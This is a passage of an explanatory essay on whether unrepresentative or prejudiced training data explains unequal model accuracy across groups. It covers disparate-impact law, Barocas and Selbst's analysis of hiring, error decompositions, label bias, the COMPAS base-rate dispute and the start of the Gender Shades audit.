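# Disparate impact and the training-data explanation of unequal model accuracy

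## Disparate impact and the claim that biased data explains unequal accuracy

Machine learning builds software from examples instead of hand-written rules. Such software screens job applicants, scores loan applications and searches photographs for faces, and much of it makes more mistakes about some social groups than about others. Researchers train image-recognition software on ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million labelled photographs. About 45% of them came from the United States and most of the rest from elsewhere in North America or from Western Europe, while 1% came from China and 2.1% from India. Shreya Shankar and colleagues found that a model trained on ImageNet was significantly worse at recognising a bridegroom when the photograph came from Pakistan or India, as Suresh and Guttag (2021) report in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*.

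The usual explanation for why a model treats groups unequally, the data explanation, is that its training data were unrepresentative or recorded existing prejudice. This combines two claims. The first, underrepresentation, is that a group supplies too few training examples for the model to learn it well. The second, pre-existing bias, is that prejudice or inequality from before the system was built enters it through the records.

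The best reason to distinguish the two is that they call for different repairs. Suresh and Guttag imagine a medical researcher whose model misses more heart attacks in women than in men. She suspects that it had too few examples, so she adds records of women who had heart attacks and retrains the model, which improves. Her colleague has built a model that rates applicants for laboratory technician jobs from their résumés, using scores that people gave to earlier candidates, and it rates women lower. He also adds many more women to the data, but nothing changes because the human scores were skewed and the new records have the same skew. Real cases are seldom as clear as this hypothetical one.

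Each claim also needs qualifying. A representative sample can still contain too few members of a group. Suresh and Guttag give the example of a population aged 18 to 40 in which 5% of people are pregnant, so a model trained on a representative sample has little data about pregnancy to learn from. *Algorithmic bias* (Fazelpour and Danks, 2021) distinguishes two ways prejudice can affect records, which look alike in the data. Racism at a university may lower some students' results, and accurate records will then show lower results. Or the students may do equally well while the staff who assess them mark them down. The second situation is label bias, meaning that the recorded answers are wrong more often, or in a worse direction, for one group. It can create a new inequality if the university bases decisions on the marks.

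### How a model learns, and how to count its mistakes

A lender that wants to predict who will repay a loan can train a model on records of past borrowers. Each record holds features, such as income and occupation, and a label, the recorded answer, which here is whether the borrower repaid. Training starts from a formula with adjustable numbers. A program runs the formula on the records, measures how much the predictions differ from the labels as a single number called the loss, and repeatedly adjusts the formula's numbers to reduce the loss. The finished formula is the model. This procedure treats the labels as correct and never checks them against what borrowers actually did.

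In Suresh and Guttag's version of the example, the lender has 1,000 records. It trains candidate models on 600, uses 100 to choose between them, and holds back 300 as test data to see how the chosen model does on people whose records weren't used to build it. The model typically outputs a score between 0 and 1, so the lender must also pick a threshold above which the system gives a positive answer.

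A benchmark is a fixed test set, separate from the training data, that many teams use to compare their models. Too few women in the training data can make a model worse at handling women, while too few in the benchmark hides that failure without changing the model. Suppose a group makes up 5% of a benchmark, and a model errs on 30% of that group and 1% of everybody else. The overall error rate is 0.05 × 30% + 0.95 × 1%, or about 2.5%, which makes the model look excellent.

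"Accuracy" covers several quantities even within one group. Suppose a hospital tries a heart-attack detector on 200 men and 200 women, and half of each group really is having a heart attack:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Heart attacks found, out of 100 | 90 | 70 |
| False alarms, out of 100 healthy people | 10 | 5 |
| Overall accuracy | 90% | 82.5% |

The true positive rate is the share of real positives that a model finds, here 90% for men and 70% for women. The false negative rate is the share it misses. The false positive rate is the share of real negatives that it wrongly flags, here 10% for men and 5% for women. An accuracy gap is the difference between two groups in one stated error measure, so its size and direction depend on the measure. In this example, the model does worse for women by 20 points on the true positive rate but better by 5 points on the false positive rate. People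 on different sides of a decision also care about different errors. A creditworthy applicant fears being wrongly refused, which is a false negative, while the lender may worry more about false positives, where it approves people who then fail to pay.

Gender classification labels a face male or female, while face recognition decides whether two images show the same person or searches a gallery for a match. A mistake in gender classification is a wrong label. Face recognition can miss a true match or report a false one, and a false match can lead police to the wrong person. Writers confuse the two tasks fairly often. For example, Abeba Birhane's entry on algorithmic bias in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes Gender Shades, a 2018 audit of commercial gender classifiers, as a test of facial recognition products. Because the tasks have different labels and errors, an accuracy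 gap in one is only weak evidence about the size of the gap in the other.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

American employment law addressed unequal outcomes from neutral-looking rules long before employers used machine learning. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employment discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Lawyers distinguish two kinds of violation. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic. Disparate impact means using a neutral-looking practice that disproportionately harms a protected group without adequate justification. Proving disparate impact does not require proof of intent.

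The second doctrine goes back to *Griggs v. Duke Power*. Before the Act, the company confined Black workers at its Dan River plant in Draper, North Carolina, to the Labor department, and in 1955 it began requiring a high-school diploma, according to the North Carolina History Project's *Griggs v. Duke Power*. By the time Willie Griggs and twelve colleagues sued, a worker needed a diploma or a passing score on intelligence tests to get or transfer into certain jobs. The trial court dismissed the case, and the court of appeals held that the Act allowed such requirements if they had no discriminatory purpose, according to the case summary in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Griggs v. Duke Power Co. Decision* (1971). The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. In its opinion, which Teaching American History reprints as *Griggs v. Duke Power Company*, the Court condemned practices that are "fair in form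 but discriminatory in operation" and made business necessity the test. Black applicants held diplomas and passed the tests at much lower rates than white applicants, and the company had not shown that either requirement was linked to doing the job well.

The word "proxy" has two meanings in this literature, which *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) separates. It can mean a stand-in for something hard to observe, or a feature that correlates with membership of a protected group. Duke Power's diploma was a poor stand-in for the future competence it supposedly indicated, but it correlated strongly with membership of a protected group.

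A disparate-impact claim under Title VII now has three steps. Barocas and Selbst (2015) described them in *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas*, submitted to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces the statute. The worker first shows that a practice disproportionately harms a protected group. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer does, the worker can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that serves the same goal but that the employer refuses to adopt. Federal enforcement of the doctrine has declined since 2025, but most writing about algorithms and discrimination still uses these steps as its framework.

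The four-fifths rule, from the federal Uniform Guidelines of 1978, is a rule of thumb for the first step. It compares a group's selection rate with that of the group with the highest rate, and a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. If 200 men and 100 women apply for a job and the employer hires 80 of the men and 25 of the women, the rates are 40% and 25%, and the ratio is 25 ÷ 40, or 0.625. The employer would have had to hire 32 women to reach 0.8. The rule is a screening test and is not conclusive by itself, and when there are few applicants, one or two hires can change the result.

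The rule compares how often an employer selects people from each group, without considering whether the selections were right. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, 40 of each are qualified, and screening software picks 40 of each. All 40 men it picks are qualified, but only 20 of the women are. The ratio of their selection rates is 1.0, while the true positive rate is 100% for men and 50% for women. Conversely, a flawless predictor selects groups at unequal rates whenever the outcome it predicts is more common in one group than another. Evidence of an accuracy gap therefore does not establish a disparate impact, or vice versa.

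### Bias from before, during and after design

In their 1996 paper *Bias in Computer Systems*, Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum sorted biases by where they come from. Pre-existing bias comes from social institutions and practices, as when a loan program marks down applicants from poor neighbourhoods because lenders have always done so. Technical bias comes from technical constraints, as when an airline booking system shows a few flights per screen and so pushes some carriers' flights onto later screens that travel agents rarely open. Emergent bias arises in use, after the design is finished, as when a bank installs a cash machine with long written instructions where many customers cannot read.

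Only pre-existing bias fits the data explanation, and only loosely. The problem with the booking system's screen did not come from data. Even pre-existing bias can arise without training data, since a programmer in 1996 could write a prejudiced rule directly into the loan program. Underrepresentation counts as pre-existing bias when exclusion kept a group out of the records, but careless data collection can cause the same shortage.

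It is harder to tell whether the data explanation covers emergent bias. Its supporters could say that the bank's designers studied the wrong customers, and Suresh and Guttag do count a mismatch between the people in the data and the people who later use the system as a failure of representation. For example, data that represent Boston may not represent Indianapolis. But people's knowledge and habits also change after a system is released, and a dataset that was adequate at release cannot have caused the bias that emerged later in the way the data explanation supposes.

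### Barocas and Selbst on hiring by data

Barocas and Selbst's *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016), an essay that first circulated in 2014, brought these strands together for employment law. Solon Barocas studied the ethics of data analysis, and Andrew Selbst was a lawyer who had previously designed circuits. They examined each stage of data mining, the search for useful patterns in large sets of records, to find ways an employer could discriminate without intending to.

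Disparate impact can originate before anyone collects data. An employer who wants "good" employees has to define "good" by something measurable, such as sales, length of service, or review scores. The chosen measure is the target variable. Reasonable people will choose different targets, and some choices can disadvantage protected groups more than others. Fairness and Machine Learning's *Introduction*, from a textbook that Barocas later co-wrote, gives a reason to worry about this stage more than the others. A badly chosen target is certain to distort a model's predictions because it is what the model learns to predict, while a badly measured feature may not distort them.

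Bias can also enter through the labelled examples. If an employer has consistently rejected graduates of women's colleges or historically black colleges, a model trained on those decisions will learn to reject them as well. If managers have underrated disabled staff, a model trained on their ratings will learn to do the same. Barocas and Selbst add a subtler case in a footnote to their testimony. A hostile workplace may assess everyone by the same formal standard and record the results correctly, but the hostility has already worsened the work of the people it targets. The labels then record those people's performance accurately but understate what they could do elsewhere.

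Data collection can leave some groups underrepresented. A firm that rarely hired members of a group has few records of their success. This shortage does the most harm when the signs of a good worker differ between groups. For example, if the few older employees who excel have different credentials from the many successful younger ones, the model will mostly learn the younger workers' credentials. Similar gaps occur outside hiring. Boston's Street Bump app used smartphone sensors to find potholes, and Kate Crawford observed that its data followed smartphone ownership, which was lower in poorer areas and among the elderly.

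Feature selection is the stage that the data explanation fits least well. No employer can record everything relevant about an applicant, and a detail that is accurate enough for sorting most people may sort a minority badly. Many employers rely on the reputation of an applicant's university, which is a weak indicator of job skills. Members of some protected groups attend the famous universities at lower rates, so employers miss more of the capable people among them. This can happen even when every record is true and the sample is complete. Barocas, in *How Machines Learn to Discriminate*, a set of lecture slides, concludes that discrimination "can be an artifact of statistical reasoning" where neither prejudice nor a skewed dataset is at work. Better information would often help, and some firms have found skilled people in overlooked groups by looking past credentials, but it costs money,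 whereas the university's name is free. The two authors ask whether that cost can justify assessing some people less accurately than others, but they do not settle the question.

Proxies, or features that reveal group membership, cause trouble even when a model predicts well. Evolv, a company that helped employers reduce staff turnover, found that the distance between home and workplace was one of the best predictors of who would quit. Because American cities are racially segregated, that distance can also be closely related to race, so Evolv dropped it, though other companies kept it. Barocas and Selbst admit that they know of no obvious way to decide how strong a correlation with race is too strong, or how relevant a feature must be to justify using it anyway.

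The last item on their list is masking, in which a prejudiced employer deliberately picks innocent-looking features that correlate with race or sex. They thought masking was possible but a minor worry, because employment discrimination is already so hard to prove that such an employer would gain little from the effort.

Barocas and Selbst are pessimistic about the law. Disparate treatment mostly doesn't apply, since nobody intended to discriminate. That leaves disparate impact, where the testimony divides the problems into models that are "too good" and models that are "not good enough". A model that relies on proxies is "too good". It predicts something that matters to the job, which supports a business-necessity defence, so the employer will probably win even though the pattern reflects past exclusion. A faulty model should be easier to challenge, but in practice the employer checks it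 against records with the same faults, so it appears accurate. Workers may see the unequal result but be unable to find the mechanism, which they need to know to identify the better alternative that the employer refused. The employer may have bought the software and be unable to change it. A court could require every selection test to be strictly necessary for the job, but Barocas and Selbst think that would nearly end data mining in hiring, which they did not want.

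They saw one fairly open route to liability, which is the use of a target variable with no real bearing on the job. Other lawyers may find their reading of Title VII too narrow, since the statute also forbids employers to "classify" workers in ways that deprive them of opportunities because of race or sex, and a court could build on that clause. Repairing a model also carries legal risk, because adjusting its results by group after the fact can look like disparate treatment.

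According to the essay's abstract, an algorithm is "only as good as the data it works with". That is close to the popular slogan "bias in, bias out", and Birhane complains that data often gets all the blame. The essay lists more sources of harm than the slogan covers. Tainted labels and patchy collection correspond to the two halves of the data explanation. Choosing a target, settling for easily obtained features, using an accurate proxy and hiding a motive are decisions that people make about data, and they can do harm even when the records are sound. A defender of the data explanation could widen "data" to include the choice of target and features, since these end up as columns in a dataset. The explanation would then cover much more, but it would no longer support the usual advice to collect more examples.

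### Sources of harm across a system's life

Suresh and Guttag extended the list beyond hiring and included harms that arise after training. Their framework has seven sources of harm, three of which arise while the data is being produced. Historical bias is present even in perfectly measured and sampled data, because the world itself is unequal; it is close to what Friedman and Nissenbaum called pre-existing bias. Representation bias is underrepresentation. Measurement bias arises when a proxy, here meaning a measurable stand-in, fits one group worse than another. Their example is COMPAS, a tool that scores the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Such tools learn from arrests as a stand-in for crime, and police patrol minority neighbourhoods more heavily, so the same conduct leads to more arrests there. COMPAS had a higher false positive rate for Black defendants than for white ones. More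 records of the same kind would not fix this, because they would have the same measurement error.

The other four arise in building, testing and using the model. Aggregation bias comes from fitting one model to groups for whom the same input means different things. Researchers studying tweets by gang-involved young people in Chicago found that general-purpose language software misread them. For example, it took a local rapper's lyrics as aggression. Evaluation bias occurs when an unrepresentative benchmark gives high scores to models that fail on the people it leaves out. Deployment bias occurs when people use a system for something other than its purpose, as when courts use a score meant to predict reoffending to help decide sentence length.

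Learning bias is the hardest of the seven to separate from the data. Engineers often prune a model, removing parts of it so that it runs on cheaper hardware. Pruning can widen the performance gap between common examples and those with rare attributes, because a model with less capacity keeps what it learned about the common ones. Training methods that protect the privacy of individual records have a similar effect, because they limit how much the model can learn from underrepresented data and so reduce its performance on that data. In both cases the group was already scarce in the data, and the engineers widened the gap through a choice unrelated to data collection. Suresh and Guttag allow that either more balanced data or a different training objective could help.

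## How group size, labels and base rates change a model's errors

A model can make more mistakes about one group than another for several statistical reasons, and adding examples of that group fixes only some of them. In the simplest case, the model has enough data but applies one rule to groups that need different ones.

### One cut-off for two groups

Here is an invented example. A hospital diagnoses a disease from a single blood reading, and in both of its patient groups the readings range evenly from 0 to 10. In group A everyone with a reading above 5 is ill. In group B everyone above 7 is. The hospital trains a model that has one cut-off, c, for all patients. If c lies between 5 and 7, the model misses ill members of A whose readings fall between 5 and c, and raises false alarms about healthy members of B whose readings fall between c and 7. The error rates are therefore (c − 5)/10 for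 A and (7 − c)/10 for B. If A makes up a share w of the patients, the average error is

w × (c − 5)/10 + (1 − w) × (7 − c)/10

Raising c by one unit adds 10w percentage points to this average and subtracts 10(1 − w). Whenever A is the majority, whether it is 51% of the patients or 99%, the increase is larger than the decrease, so the average is lowest at c = 5. Group A then has no errors, and group B has an error rate of 20%, all false alarms.

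When the groups are the same size, the two effects cancel and every cut-off from 5 to 7 gives the same average error of 10%. A cut-off of 6 gives both groups an error of 10%, but a cut-off of 5 gives A no errors and B 20%. Since both cut-offs have the same average error, balancing the group sizes is not enough to make the errors equal here.

How much balancing the data helps depends on the loss function. If each mistake is weighted by its distance from that group's true cut-off, the best shared cut-off is 5w + 7(1 − w), where w is A's share of the patients. That is 5.2 when A is 90% of the patients and 6 when the groups are equal in size. Balancing the data would cut B's error rate from 18% to 10% but raise A's from 2% to 10%.

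More patients wouldn't help in either version, since the example already assumes that the hospital knows the true cut-offs. A model with a separate cut-off for each group would make no mistakes. Suresh and Guttag use the term aggregation bias for the problem of applying one rule to groups that need different ones. Their medical example is HbA1c, a blood measure that doctors use to diagnose and monitor diabetes. Studies suggest that its levels differ in complex ways across ethnicities and genders, so a single rule for reading it may suit only the largest group, or nobody.

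### Learning curves for groups

Real training sets are finite, and a model that has seen few members of a group must estimate that group's pattern from a small and erratic sample. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, proposed a formula for how a group's loss falls as data accumulates:

loss ≈ a/m^r + b/n^s + d

Here m is the number of training examples from the group and n is the number from all groups. The researchers estimated the other parameters separately for each group by training models on subsets of different sizes. Only the group's own examples reduce the first term of the loss, while examples from any group reduce the second. The last term, d, is the loss that would remain however much data of the same kind was added.

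A simple case shows why the formula needs two counts. Suppose pay rises with experience at the same rate in two groups but starts at a different level in each. Examples from either group help a model estimate the rate, but only a group's own examples help it estimate that group's starting level.

Rolf and colleagues fitted the formula to five datasets and got very different curves. In one task, a model classified pictures of animals and vehicles by whether the subject moved by air or by land. Almost all the loss depended on the group's own count, and the exponent r for animals was 0.47, so ten times as many animal pictures would cut the loss by about two-thirds. For skin lesions in patients aged 55 and over, r was 0.20, and ten times as many images would cut the loss by only 37%. In a third task, a model predicted from census records whether a person earned more than $50,000. The fitted floor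 for men was an error rate of 16%. The floor for women was practically zero, but r was 0.018, so ten times as many women would lower the first term by only about 4%, which makes that term hard to distinguish from a floor.

The formula also implies that, if the constants are the same for every group, a minority makes up a larger share of the training set that minimizes average loss across the population than it does of the population itself. This weakens the argument that good average performance requires small minority samples. With r = 0.5, for instance, a group that is 10% of the population would make up about 19% of that training set. The reason is that early examples of a group reduce its loss much more than later ones, and the majority usually has plenty of examples already.

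Rolf and colleagues warn against taking the fitted numbers literally, because many different combinations fit the same data. They tried using curves from a pilot set of 5,000 book reviews to choose the mix of two genres in a new set of 40,000. Over ten repetitions, the recommended share for one genre ranged from almost nothing to 82%. They also found a case where extra data hurt, which the formula assumes never happens. Their full skin-lesion training set had 16,965 images, of which 7,401 came from a single study and were all benign. On lesions from the other studies, leaving that study out raised the model's chance of scoring a malignant lesion above a benign one from 0.890 to 0.905.

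Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, also found such curves unstable and used straight lines instead. They further trained working models on datasets of a fixed size, varying one group's share from 0% to 100%. Accuracy for some groups rose steeply with their share, while for others it was just as high when the dataset included none of their examples. Neither a group's scarcity in the original training data nor the model's poor initial performance on the group consistently predicted whether it would benefit from a larger share.

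Their explanation is that a group's share of the training data matters when the model represents that group differently from the others internally. They tested this on handwritten digits, coloured red or green, with a model that had to say whether each digit was odd or even. Colour is irrelevant to that task, and the model handled each colour whether or not its further training included it. But it needed examples of both low and high digits, because it cannot judge whether a digit is odd without some idea of which digit it is. In two large radiology models, balancing the data by type of X-ray view or procedure raised average accuracy by about three percentage points, but balancing by gender or race had little effect.

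This result counts somewhat against the data explanation, but less than it seems to. Each dataset had a fixed size, so a larger share for one group meant fewer examples of another, and the starting models had already learned from earlier data. Alloula and colleagues worry that people could misuse the result as a reason not to collect data about marginalised groups.

### Bias, variance and noise

In *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018) split an accuracy gap into parts to work out which repair it needs. Their definitions involve many models of the same kind, each trained on a fresh sample of the same size. The main prediction for any one person is the most common answer among these models. The best possible prediction is the one that would be right most often for people with the same recorded features.

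Bias, in this statistical sense, has nothing to do with prejudice. It is the loss that arises because the main prediction differs from the best possible one. Variance is the loss that arises because individual models, trained on different samples, stray from the main prediction. Noise is what even the best possible prediction gets wrong, since people with identical records can have different outcomes. A group's expected error is the sum of the three, so the gap between groups A and B is

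|(noise A − noise B) + (bias A − bias B) + (variance A − variance B)|

For yes-or-no predictions, some of these terms need a minus sign. For example, when the main prediction is wrong, a model that differs from it gives the right answer, so variance can reduce the error. The differences can also cancel, so two groups may have the same error rate for unrelated reasons.

| Main source of the gap | What has gone wrong | Remedy |
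|---|---|---|
| Bias | The type of model is too rigid to fit both groups | A more flexible type of model |
| Variance | One group has too few examples, or more varied ones | More examples of that group |
| Noise | The recorded features predict the outcome less well for one group | Better or additional features |

Only the second row shows underrepresentation. In the blood-reading example, group B's 20% error is all bias, because Chen and colleagues allow the best possible prediction to use group membership, and the single cut-off does not use it. If the hospital had no record of which patients belonged to which group, the same errors would count as noise, and to reduce them staff would need to record something that distinguished the groups.

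Chen and colleagues prove that when noise differs between groups, no model can close the accuracy gap without either using more information or departing from the best possible predictions. Many methods for making models fairer depart from those predictions, which usually makes the models worse for somebody. Chen and colleagues object to this, especially in medicine, and would rather spend money on data first.

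Three case studies gave different results. The strongest support for the data explanation came from predicting book ratings from review text. The mean squared error was 0.224 for books by men and 0.358 for books by women, and the fitted curves suggested that enough extra reviews of women's books might eliminate the gap.

The second used census records of 32,561 people to predict who earned over $50,000, the same task that Rolf and colleagues later used. The model missed 44.8% of high-earning women and 38.8% of high-earning men, and it wrongly predicted a high income for 3.3% of the other women and 11.1% of the other men. Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 people cut the gap in false negative rates by 40%. But Chen and colleagues estimated that, with unlimited data of the same kind, the false negative gap would still be about 4 points and the false positive gap about 8 points,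 no smaller than the false positive gap they had measured. Part of the problem was in managerial jobs, where the model missed 41.2% of high-earning women and only 15.7% of high-earning men. They suggest that a finer breakdown of those jobs might help, which would mean collecting more detailed data about the same people.

The third predicted deaths in intensive care from the clinical notes of 25,879 patients. White patients were 70.8% of the total, but Hispanic patients, who were 3.4%, had the lowest error, so group size evidently did not determine the ranking. Black and Hispanic patients died at similar rates, 10.9% and 10.3%, yet the model's error differed considerably between them. More training data reduced the error for every group and narrowed some of the gaps. The largest differences were among patients with particular conditions, such as cancer, where the error ranged from 12% to 30%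 between ethnic groups.

Developers can estimate the variance term of the decomposition by retraining on different subsets of the data, but bias and noise are hard to estimate when there are many features, so they may be unable to tell which row of the table describes their model. Chen and colleagues also leave prejudice in the labels out of scope, and all of their calculations treat the recorded outcomes as the truth.

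### When the labels are wrong

Wrong labels cause a different kind of error from scarce labels. Suppose 60% of the people in group B with a certain set of features are truly positive, so a model with a threshold of 0.5 should classify them as positive. If the clerks who compiled the records entered 20% of B's positives as negatives, only 48% (0.8 × 60%) of these people appear as positive, and a model that learns the records perfectly classifies them all as negative. The same happens for any set of features where the true probability of being positive is between 0.5 and 0.625. More records from the same clerks don't fix the error, because they only bring the model's estimate closer to 48%.

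A test set with the same labeling fault would hide these errors and make the worse model look better. Suppose that 60 of 100 such people are positive, but only 48 are labeled positive. The model answers negative for all 100, which is right for 40 of them, but the test counts 52 answers as correct. A sound model that answered positive for all 100 would be right for 60, but the test would count only 48 as correct.

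*Fairness On The Ground* (2021) points out that the common fairness measures, including comparisons of false positive rates, also depend on supposedly true labels. Researchers often acknowledge that these labels might be biased but rarely measure by how much. Errors in the labels can also lead to a poorly chosen threshold. In *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability*, Stanley, Mehta and colleagues (2025) deliberately mislabelled some mammograms from the manufacturer that supplied most of their data. The model's true positive rate for that manufacturer's images was 0.898 when they set the threshold using correct labels and 0.518 when they used labels with the same errors.

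The 48% example also assumes that the model can tell who belongs to group B. If it can't, it learns from both groups together. If the two groups are equally common among people with these features and A's labels are correct, the recorded share of positives is the average of 60% and 48%, or 54%. The model's answer is then still yes, so A's correct labels partly protect B. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) reports experiments that fit this account: mislabelling one group's positives did more harm the more easily a model could distinguish the groups. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) derives a similar dependence mathematically. Deleting the group from the features may not prevent the model from distinguishing the groups, because other features can reveal who belongs to each.

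Information that identifies the group would have fixed the blood test, but here it lets the model learn the clerks' errors more exactly. The experiments in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) suggest that label bias may also be more harmful than underrepresentation.

Bad labels are hard to find without a correct set to compare them with. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (Parikh, Frank and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem in software that outlines objects in pictures, such as skin lesions. The method trains a model on part of the data, applies it to the rest, and counts the places where a confident prediction contradicts the human outline. If these contradictions are concentrated in one group and mostly go in one direction, the outlines for that group are suspect. The method needs no correct labels, but the model's prediction may be wrong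 rather than the human outline. For real skin images with no better outlines available, Parikh and colleagues say they could not attribute the differences between lighter and darker skin to label error alone.

### Base rates and the COMPAS dispute

Even with ample data and correct labels, groups can have unequal error rates because the outcome is more common in one of them. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, stated the connection as an identity that holds within any single group. It uses four quantities:

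- p, the prevalence or base rate, is the share of the group that has the outcome.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of the people flagged by the model who really have the outcome.
- FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates.

In a group of N people, pN have the outcome, and the model correctly flags pN × (1 − FNR) of them. The other (1 − p)N do not have it, and the model wrongly flags (1 − p)N × FPR of those. From the definition of PPV, the ratio of wrong flags to correct ones is (1 − PPV)/PPV. Therefore

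[(1 − p) × FPR] / [p × (1 − FNR)] = (1 − PPV)/PPV

and rearranging gives

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR but different base rates, their false positive rates have to differ. Suppose a tool has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.35 in each of two groups of 3,000 defendants. In the first group, half reoffend. The tool flags 975 of those 1,500 people, and a PPV of 0.6 means that it also flags 650 of the 1,500 who do not reoffend, or about 43%. In the second group, 40% reoffend. The tool flags 780 of those 1,200 people and 520 of the other 1,800, or about 29%. A person who would not have reoffended is therefore 1.5 times as likely to be flagged in the first group as in the second.

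This arithmetic was central to the argument about COMPAS, a tool that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* used scores from Broward County, Florida, where officials consulted them when deciding whom to release before trial. The scores run from 1 to 10, and the reporters treated 5 and above as higher risk. They counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending.

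| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Not rearrested, scored low | 990 | 1,139 |
| Not rearrested, scored higher | 805 | 349 |
| Rearrested, scored low | 532 | 461 |
| Rearrested, scored higher | 1,369 | 505 |
| False positive rate | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants, because those who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as comparable white defendants to have a higher-risk score. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that a higher-risk score meant about the same thing for both groups. *Response to ProPublica*, a web page from Northpointe's successor, equivant, says the reporters chose statistics that ignored the groups' different base rates.

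Both sides had their figures broadly right. The rearrest rate was 51% among Black defendants and 39% among white defendants, so by Chouldechova's identity, a tool with equal PPVs could not have equal error rates. But the difference in rearrest rates explains only part of the gap in false positive rates. With the same PPV and FNR as for white defendants, COMPAS would have had a false positive rate of about 38% for Black defendants. The actual rate was 45%, mainly because COMPAS rated a larger share of rearrested Black defendants than of rearrested white defendants as higher-risk, and in doing so also flagged more Black defendants who were not rearrested.

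Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result about risk scores that doesn't involve a threshold. They considered three conditions. A score of, say, 30% should mean a 30% chance of reoffending in each group. The average score should be the same in both groups among people who would reoffend, and also among people who would not. Scores can meet all three conditions only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal, and they can come close only if one of those cases nearly holds. The theorem also applies to a judge who estimates risks without a computer.

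These results mean that unequal false positive rates alone do not show that a developer was prejudiced or that a group was missing from the data. Balancing the training set also does not change how common the outcome is. But better prediction can shrink the gap in false positive rates. In the illustration with 3,000 defendants in each group, raising the PPV to 0.9 without changing the FNR would reduce the false positive rates from 43% and 29% to about 7% and 5%. COMPAS's PPV was well below 0.9, and better features might have helped.

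The mathematics also doesn't determine which quantity to equalise. Chouldechova says one can accept unequal false negative rates, false positive rates or PPVs. Under the first option, bringing the false positive rate for Black defendants down to the white level with the same PPV would have made the tool miss about 70% of the Black defendants who were later rearrested. She thinks unequal PPVs may be preferable in some cases. One way to get them is to set a different threshold for each race, but in American law that risks a claim of disparate treatment.

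A mathematical explanation of unequal error rates doesn't make their consequences fair. Chouldechova considers a rule that gives everyone above the threshold a longer penalty than everyone below it. Among people who would not reoffend, the average difference in penalty between the groups is the gap in false positive rates multiplied by the difference between the two penalties. If a higher-risk COMPAS score meant 12 months in jail and a low one meant none, Black defendants who were not rearrested would spend about two and a half months longer in jail, on average, than white defendants who were not rearrested. She calls this disparate impact, though she uses the phrase more loosely than a court would. Among defendants who were not rearrested, the odds of a higher-risk score were still 1.72 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants after she adjusted for age, sex, prior offences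 and the seriousness of the charge.

*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that a mistake in assembling ProPublica's two-year dataset inflated the overall base rate of rearrest from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting the mistake also changes the PPVs, but it has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, because each is calculated only among people with the same recorded outcome, so ProPublica's main finding still holds.

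A more serious doubt is whether arrests are the right outcome to count. Chouldechova notes that American police solved only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in the FBI figures she used, so some of the people recorded as not reoffending probably did. If police catch offenders in one group more often, the base rates contain label bias. Suppose that 62.5% of people in each of two groups reoffend, and that police arrest 80% of the offenders in one group and 64% in the other. The recorded base rates are then 50% and 40%, as in the earlier illustration, and the same tool would again show false positive rates of 43% and 29%. An analyst who saw only the arrests would wrongly attribute the gap to a difference in behaviour. In *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020) tested how much such assumptions matter on two real sets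 of criminal justice records, and found that even small biases in the arrest data could call an analysis of a tool's fairness into question.

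## The Gender Shades audit of commercial gender classifiers

Much of the data explanation's fame comes from an audit of software that labels faces male or female. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested products from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a Chinese face-analysis service, and found that all three made most of their mistakes on women with darker skin. Joy Buolamwini was a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, and Timnit Gebru worked at Microsoft Research. In *Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini*, Buolamwini (2019) told a committee of the US House of Representatives that face-analysis software had once failed to detect her face until she put on a white mask.

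### A benchmark of parliamentarians

The test sets in use at the time were poorly suited to finding such a gap. In 2015 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that tests face software, reported that nine gender classifiers were between 1.8% and 12.5% less accurate on women than on men. NIST used country of origin as a stand-in for ethnicity, and none of its ten locations was in Africa or the Caribbean.

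Buolamwini and Gebru labelled the faces in two benchmarks, IJB-A and Adience, by skin type. IJB-A, which NIST released in 2015, contained 500 public figures and was meant to be geographically diverse. Adience, from 2014, was designed for gender and age classification. Most of the people in both had lighter skin, so the researchers built a third benchmark, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark.

| | IJB-A | Adience | Pilot Parliaments |
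|---|---|---|---|
| Darker women | 4.4% | 7.4% | 21.3% |
| Darker men | 16.0% | 6.4% | 25.0% |
| Lighter women | 20.2% | 44.6% | 23.3% |
| Lighter men | 59.4% | 41.6% | 30.3% |
| People labelled | 500 | 2,194 | 1,270 |

In IJB-A, 4.4% means 22 women. A classifier could have mislabelled every one of them and still scored above 95%.

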